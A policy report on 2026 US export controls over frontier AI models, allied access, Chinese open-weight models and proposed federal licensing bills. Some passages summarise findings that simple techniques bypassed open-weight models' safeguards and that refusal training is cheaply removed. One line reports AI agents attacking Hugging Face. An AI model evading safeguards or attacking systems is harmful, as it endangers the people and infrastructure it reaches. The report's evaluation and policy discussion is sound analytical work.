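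Britain's testers had early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but no EU institution did. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and infrastructure rely on. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission access to a new model.

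On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Anthropic's partner programme. The Commission confirmed only "several productive meetings" about possible access (Foo, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, 2026), though some accounts treated the agreement as complete. An ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times that Anthropic had made an offer and the two sides were still settling the conditions (Dubois and Murgia, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, 2026). Part of the remaining work was on the European side, which had to set up secure arrangements for using the model (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

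The American export order came eleven days later. A Commission spokesman first confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Nine days earlier, Anthropic had released the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. The EU had waited more than three months for Mythos 5. The EU did better with OpenAI, which had given ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra by the same date.

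The Commission had threatened to use the AI Act if necessary. Its powers under the Act began on 2 August, so the threat may have helped. But the spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission has not announced a formal demand for access to a model.

The act would also have been a poor substitute for an agreement. It lets the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but it is unclear whether that power would let ENISA use Mythos to scan a hospital's software for flaws. A developer could also argue that a model it supplies only to American organisations is not on the EU market. The Commission's best reply would be that Europeans can already buy Fable, the public version of Mythos.

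### What the June shutdown did

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and foreign customers lost access for more than two weeks. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). As worded, the order covered a British government tester as much as a private customer, so allied governments had no special protection.

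The law firm HSF Kramer notes that in companies with staff in several countries, a team in the United States might be allowed to use a model but not to share it with foreign colleagues, even those in the same office. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey a similar order while keeping its models available to Americans. Users from allied countries would still lose access.

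Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Europe depended too much on American technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his own country for putting safety rules ahead of building AI capacity. Those concerns were reasonable even though the outage was short, because nobody abroad knew how long it would last or what would end it.

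### The G7 talks

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" at being treated differently. The leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban, according to three diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could have been countries or companies.

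President Emmanuel Macron of France discussed the idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had come to the summit (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that access was also in America's interest because "our financial systems are interconnected" (The National, 2026). A European bank that cannot find its own flaws is a risk to the American banks it deals with.

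The summit produced no published scheme for access. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Bitter (2026) quotes two further commitments in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*: to share data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI, and to exchange more information through the G7's existing group of cyber experts.

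These commitments could make one country's test results more useful to another, but they do not oblige Washington or any developer to hand over a model. Nine days after the summit, Washington first eased the export order, but only for "certain US organisations" (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). Allied users had to wait until the Commerce Department dropped the controls altogether. The American and British institutes jointly tested a model in July, but it was China's Kimi K3, which neither Washington nor an American company had reason to protect.

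### Britain loses access and gets it back

Britain had the closest testing relationship with American developers of any ally, but it proved fragile. On 25 September, a British official confirmed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

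Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reports that the White House request covered those models too.

A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense because each additional user raises the risk of theft or leaks. But UK AISI had handled unreleased models for years, and British networks run much of the same software as American ones. UK AISI's tests also give the developer and the US government a second assessment before the public can use a model.

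The request lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, and that American developers could again share models with Britain before release without displeasing the White House (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). UK AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

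No text of the request or its reversal has been published. The official who defended the request said that American review before foreign testing was "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests a standing rule. But the federal review framework is secret, and according to Conner, nobody outside the process can say whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain may have received an exception that officials can withdraw; otherwise, one White House office interrupted an ally's testing with only a request.

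### The choices open to an ally

An ally's cheapest option is to build its own testing institute. Any government can test a publicly sold model and examine published weights without anyone's permission. Skilled testers also give an ally something to bargain with. UK AISI has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, so Washington loses a useful source of evidence when it shuts the institute out. However, expertise did not prevent the September request, and testers can learn little about what an unrestricted model can do from a public version with its filters on.

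A written agreement with the United States would address that weakness. It could guarantee an allied institute access within a fixed number of days after the American review, and require notice and reasons before any interruption. It could also exempt named allied agencies from future export orders, which is roughly what the G7 leaders discussed. The American government would give up some discretion, but it also wants allies to keep building on American technology. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage for a while and then push allies to depend less on the United States.

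Allies have something to offer in return for access to American models. Japan, South Korea and Britain already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and advanced manufacturing, and their cooperation could be extended to include access to models. A binding treaty on AI safety looks much further off. Britain wants to pursue common standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, while President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

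An ally could also build its own models, which no foreign government could switch off. This is the slowest and most expensive option. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Nine days before the shutdown, the Commission proposed a law to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years. The wider package requires an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

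Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should join the AI race. She suggests smaller, more efficient models, and questions whether a gap of a few percentage points in ability justifies the cost of closing it. She is probably right for many uses, since a hospital that loses its American model doesn't need the best model in the world to draft letters. Her argument is weaker for cybersecurity. OpenAI's models went from failing UK AISI's hardest hacking test to passing it in about two months, so a defender with the older model could have missed the route an attacker would use.

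An ally's remaining option is to set conditions for selling models in its own market, as the EU and South Korea have done and Britain is considering. Such rules can require information and testing from a developer that would otherwise refuse, and a large market gives the developer a reason to comply. Critics usually object that companies will release models late or not at all. Research by GovAI, which Smith cites against the British clause, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

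Those figures are weaker evidence against new rules than Smith suggests. Britain had no frontier law, yet its delay rate was well over half the EU's, so the AI Act is unlikely to explain most of the EU's delays.

Allies can use their own market rules to block an American model, but they need American consent to gain access to one. If the Commerce Department again barred foreigners from a model, a developer that met a European or Korean demand for access could be committing an export offence in the United States. The developer would almost certainly obey the American ban, because the penalties for breaking it include prison.

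## Models whose weights anyone can download

No government can cut off a user who already has a copy of a model's weights. Open-weight models therefore appeal to foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but most of the oversight that works on hosted models doesn't work on open-weight ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese. They trail the leading American models by some months, and many American companies use them. Among Western companies, Mistral of France released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

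### What a developer gives up by publishing

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that filters, monitoring and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. The table compares what each control can do before and after the developer publishes the weights.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer runs them on every exchange | The user can leave them out |
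| Training the model to refuse | Only the developer can change it | The user can retrain the model to comply |
| Closing accounts | Cuts off a known abuser | There is no account to close |
| Monitoring | The developer can see misuse and report it | The developer sees nothing |
| Repairing a weak safeguard | Protects every user's copy at once | Works only where users install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Ends the developer's own distribution; existing copies keep working |

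Several laws are much less effective as a result. A developer cannot report an incident to California if it happens on someone else's server and the developer never learns of it. The European Commission could order Mistral to stop distributing a model, but people would still have the copies they had already made.

Retraining a model to stop refusing requests is cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost for one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Many attackers would not need to retrain the model at all. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used known tricks to bypass its training. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without the malicious framing.

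Its successor, GLM-5.3, has weak safeguards too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results on the earlier model also suggest weak safeguards.

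Open weights also have advantages. A hospital can run a model without sending patient data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and rely on it staying available. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder. Attackers benefit too. The House committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

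### How far behind the Chinese models are

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on nine benchmarks. The gap was widest in hacking and in translating software between programming languages. On the ExploitBench hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On PortBench, the private translation test, the scores in the same order were 41.7%, 78.0% and 80.1%. There was almost no gap in mathematics, partly because all the models scored above 95% on most of the tests.

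Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The next table expresses the gap as time, by matching each Chinese model with an American model of similar ability that came out earlier.

| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Similar American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
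| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, building complete attacks | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the Chinese models had narrowed the gap. In July 2026 the institute would not predict whether they could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Evaluations of GLM-5.3 largely settled that question within weeks. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's,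 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest American models.

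The House committee writes that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview after five months, which is a shorter lead but still a lead. Ahmed (2026), however, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects pressure from chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

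### Where export law stops

The Commerce Department used export law to take Fable 5 off the market, but it could hardly have done the same to an open-weight model. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover published technology, meaning technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Weights on an open website usually meet that test, and even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule exempted them. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Secretary Lutnick would have had almost no authority to require a license for them on 12 June.

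The exemption depends partly on the developer's licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy a model and pass it on. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. If an American developer's licence limited redistribution, the department could argue that the weights were not fully published. A ruling in the department's favour would not bring back copies already abroad.

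The law mainly governs what leaves the United States, so it is poorly suited to controlling Chinese models that Americans download. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it controlled goods or technology. The listing does not stop an American company from downloading Z.ai's model.

### The points that remain open to control

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right points. The earliest is the supply of chips for training, and the last point at which controls can affect every user is just before the weights are published.

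On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. The delay was about as long as OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI kept its filters and account checks after the public launch, whereas Z.ai gave up control of its model once it released the weights.

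A government can also test a model if the developer offers it as a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, though Moonshot was free to ignore the results.

The government can more easily regulate an American developer's weights before they are published, because the export-control exemption for published technology does not yet apply. The Commerce Department could require a licence before the developer sent them abroad. Whether it could use that power to prevent publication is untested, and Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

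The voluntary federal review reportedly covers only models whose weights stay private. If so, it leaves out American open models, where an early check matters most because developers can't undo a mistake once the weights are public.

Officials have not disclosed enough about the review to show whether Ergo went through it. The index of withheld records names no models and ends on 17 September, more than two months before Amazon released Ergo. Amazon was also not among the five developers whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, so if Large 4 took more than 10^25 operations to train, the AI Office should have received a report on it by the day of release.

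After a model's weights are published, a government can pressure the sites that host them, such as Hugging Face, where CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2. Taking a model off a popular site would make it harder for casual users to find, but anyone with a copy could post it elsewhere under a new name.

Cloud companies are a better chokepoint, because few people own machines that can run the best open models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, so just holding them takes at least three Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will have to rent that much hardware, and a cloud company can check who they are and close their accounts. But the company may not know which model a customer is running, and the bill may not look unusual. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with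 DeepSeek V4 Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

### What the House chairs recommend

Governments can also decide what they and their suppliers use. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), one aim was to find out whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

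The chairs found that Chinese models are already part of ordinary American services. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months.

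Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models. Airbnb runs its versions on servers in the United States, and the chairs accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They worry more about dependence and hidden behaviour that ordinary tests might miss. They compare the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove.

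The chairs make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- start a national effort to build American open-weight models;
- set a standard for where companies get their models;
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
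- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The bill of materials is the most practical of these, because a contractor cannot obey a ban if it does not know that a product contains a renamed version of Qwen. The ban would work on companies with federal contracts to lose, and would reduce dependence on the banned models where it could do the most damage. None of this would hinder a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3. Defenders would at least learn from systematic evaluation what that criminal could do with the model, but CAISI has few staff and a small budget.

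### Whether restricting American models only moves users elsewhere

Critics of the June export order argue that restrictions on American models push users towards Chinese ones that nobody can restrict. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders, though CAISI dates the release three days later. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

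The timing shows that Z.ai saw a chance to win customers, but it isn't evidence that the order produced the model, which must have been in development long before. Whether the model was "comparable" also depends on the user. Someone who wanted help with spreadsheets could have switched to GLM-5.2 with little loss, but an attacker would have given up a good deal of capability, because CAISI rated the model's hacking ability equal to that of an American model from February and far below that of Mythos Preview. The critics have a stronger case about the particular bypass that prompted the order, since Anthropic found that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

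The best reply to the critics is that a lead of a few months is long enough to repair important software. About twenty weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, and Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than half that time. According to an August analysis in Just Security, export controls are unlikely to decide who leads in AI but may buy time.

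That reply supports giving defenders a model first, but it offers little support for the June order, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as attackers. Time helps only if organisations install the repairs, and Anthropic says that patching is now slower than finding flaws.

The length of the lead suggests how long a restriction can be useful. A 30-day federal review takes up only part of a four-to-seven-month lead. A restriction that outlasts the lead mostly burdens people who obey it, because by then attackers can download a similar model. GLM-5.3 has already weakened the case for withholding abilities like those of Mythos Preview from ordinary security teams. The case for restricting newer, more capable models such as GPT-6 Astra is stronger.

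Restrictions might also lengthen the American lead by making distillation harder. The House chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, and recommend penalizing companies that extract them. But Mythos Preview was never open to the public, and Z.ai still matched its ability to build attacks within five months. Limiting access to one model is therefore unlikely to slow a capable rival for long.

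The chairs' proposal for American open-weight models could shorten the lead if the government carries it out carelessly. An American model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they do not already have, and would give companies like Airbnb an alternative to Qwen. A model much better at hacking would give attackers new abilities without giving defenders the months to prepare that they had before GLM-5.3. The government could avoid this by having CAISI compare each American model with the best open one before its developer publishes the weights.

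## Whether the American system amounts to licensing, and what Congress proposes

No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, but critics on the left and right call the practice that emerged after June 2026 licensing. The White House denies that it is. The label matters to developers because an agency that refuses a licence usually has to give reasons and defend them in court, while a company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal.

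### The five parts of a licensing system

Ordinary licensing, such as the approval of new medicines, has five parts: a duty to apply, a published standard, a decision with reasons, a power to refuse, and a right of appeal. The duty to apply and the power to refuse give the government control, and the other three protect applicants from its misuse.

| Part | Under Executive Order 14409 | In practice, June to December 2026 |
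|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | None | OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 about a month before launch; the head of BIS warned companies to use the order's route |
| Published standard | None; the threshold is classified | None; the framework is secret too |
| Decision with reasons | None required | Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave Anthropic no reasons; officials published none for GPT-5.6 |
| Power to refuse | None | Officials approved GPT-5.6's early customers; an export order took two Anthropic models off the market |
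| Appeal | No right to enforce the order in court | Limited review of export orders |

Export orders are unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts normally set aside arbitrary agency decisions. A developer can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. It can also appeal inside the department to the under secretary who runs BIS, but that official works for the secretary who signed the June letter.

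The government therefore has a rough version of the controls found in a licensing system, while developers have almost none of the protections.

### Who calls it licensing, and who denies it

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He accepts that another administration might have acted much as this one did over Mythos, but he objects to a president controlling releases alone, in secret and without authority from Congress.

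Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, reached a similar view from the political right. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that its voluntary programme would really be involuntary. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened, he wrote that events had proved him correct. He complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

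The White House denies that the American system amounts to licensing, and legally it is right. It cites the order's clause against mandatory licensing and says OpenAI needed no permission to launch GPT-5.6.

The two cases behind the dispute differ, however. Anthropic had already released its models when the Commerce Department acted on a reported defect, so the June order was closer to a product recall than to the refusal of a licence. The government's handling of GPT-5.6 was much closer to licensing, because officials approved the first customers and reportedly cleared the public launch. There is less evidence of licensing for later models. The government continued to tell AI labs which partners it had cleared, but according to the public record, OpenAI decided for itself when GPT-6 Astra was ready.

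"De facto licensing" is thus a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch and of how the government approves early users. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the term fits every release since then. The White House also continues to issue instructions that are not based on a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

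Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* interprets the order as more a partnership than a restraint, in which the White House gains influence over who uses new technology and the leading companies gain official standing that smaller rivals lack. On this view, making the process compulsory would only entrench the arrangement. The theory helps explain why OpenAI welcomed the order, but it fits badly with what happened to Anthropic.

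### The main bills

Four bills would write federal oversight into law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

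The oldest of the four is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025.

The table shows where each bill stood in early December 2026. "July" marks details from the FRONTIER Act's original text, and a dash means the published summaries give no detail on that point.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
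|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revised; no Republican sponsor | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Trigger | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones (July) | Advanced models | Frontier models | Training compute above 10^26 operations |
| Regulator | New Commerce Department office | New Commerce Department office | New Commerce Department regulator, with powers for CAISI | Energy Department |
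| Testing | Independent verifiers, licensed by the regulator (July) | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Compulsory federal programme |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes; every release needs approval | Yes; also emergency orders to halt a model | Bars deployment by developers that do not comply |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day (July) | – | Civil penalties, plus liability for some harm to third parties | At least $1 million a day |
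| Court review | – | – | Sponsors promise "due process" | – |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | – |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three newer bills that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalizing the administration's current approach. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His bill assigns testing to outside verifiers rather than government staff.

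The FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead of models. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the revised July version of the bill, which would require developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. State attorneys general could opt in to receive those reports and help enforce the law. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to block a model would probably have to decide case by case how much danger justified blocking it.

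The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government staff would test models inside the companies, even before the companies used them internally. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the power to stop dangerous models as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger.

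Under the draft, the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without detailed safety standards to guide the decision. Critics see much the same defect in the present system.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is best understood as requiring testing now and leaving the decision on licensing for later, though accounts differ on how close it comes to licensing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a model as barred from interstate commerce until it meets safety criteria. But the bill itself, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), describes the programme as a way to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days the government would have to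 send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis by a research institute that considers superintelligence a threat to civilization, notes that even nationalization is among the options for study.

Other proposals deal only with shutting models down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or stop them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of catastrophic harm. Such a law would have given the government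 a clearer basis for the June order against Anthropic, but only if officials had been willing to say Fable 5 was capable of such harm.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to block than they are now.

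### What the bills would do to state laws

Trahan and Obernolte first proposed much broader federal preemption. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June, would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording fits California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all regulate how companies assess and manage their models. The draft would probably have left in place many laws about how people use AI.

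Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. The draft did improve on state laws in one respect: its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore have been reportable. But the draft omitted incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which California's law covers.

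The sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed the July bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the sponsors' summary still listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The July bill also dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could have reported an incident to the new under secretary, but the bill would not have protected them from being fired for it.

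By December, all three newer bills left stronger state laws in place, so they would not provide most of the uniformity that companies had hoped to get from a federal law.

None of the bills is close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable that month for voting on its own AI bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote. In October, Hashim and Irwin thought a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was also a long way from a deal (2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

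Any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control the next one, so they can reintroduce their bills and hold hearings on the secret framework. President Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

### Constitutional limits on a licence

A statute would resolve the complaint that the president is acting without Congress, but it could still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which is government control of speech before publication. They have not settled whether a model's weights or its answers count as speech.

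The closest precedents on model weights are cases about encryption. In the 1990s the government required people to get an export licence before publishing encryption software online. A federal appeals panel in California ruled in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999) that source code is protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected expression.

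Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can do that with billions of numbers. Even code that counts as speech does not get complete protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably restrict some weights because of the models' hacking ability, as long as the restriction was not much broader than the danger required.

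A model's answers look more like ordinary speech. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and does not settle the matter. Whatever courts decide about output in general, the government could hardly make approval depend on the political views in a model's output. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could already be secretly demanding changes to those views.

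If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing law would need strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short deadline and prove its case, and that a judge must rule promptly. The court has also refused to let officials license publication without clear standards. A compulsory version of today's secret federal review would fail those tests, but Congress could write a law that passes them.

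The Constitution applies even when a system is informal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten companies with regulation to make them suppress someone else's speech. A developer relying on that case would have to prove a threat and show that its model, or the model's output, is protected speech. It would also have to be willing to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

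Disclosure laws raise smaller First Amendment problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. Courts give the government more leeway to require factual information about a product, so a duty to publish test results is easier to defend than a duty to take a position on a disputed subject.

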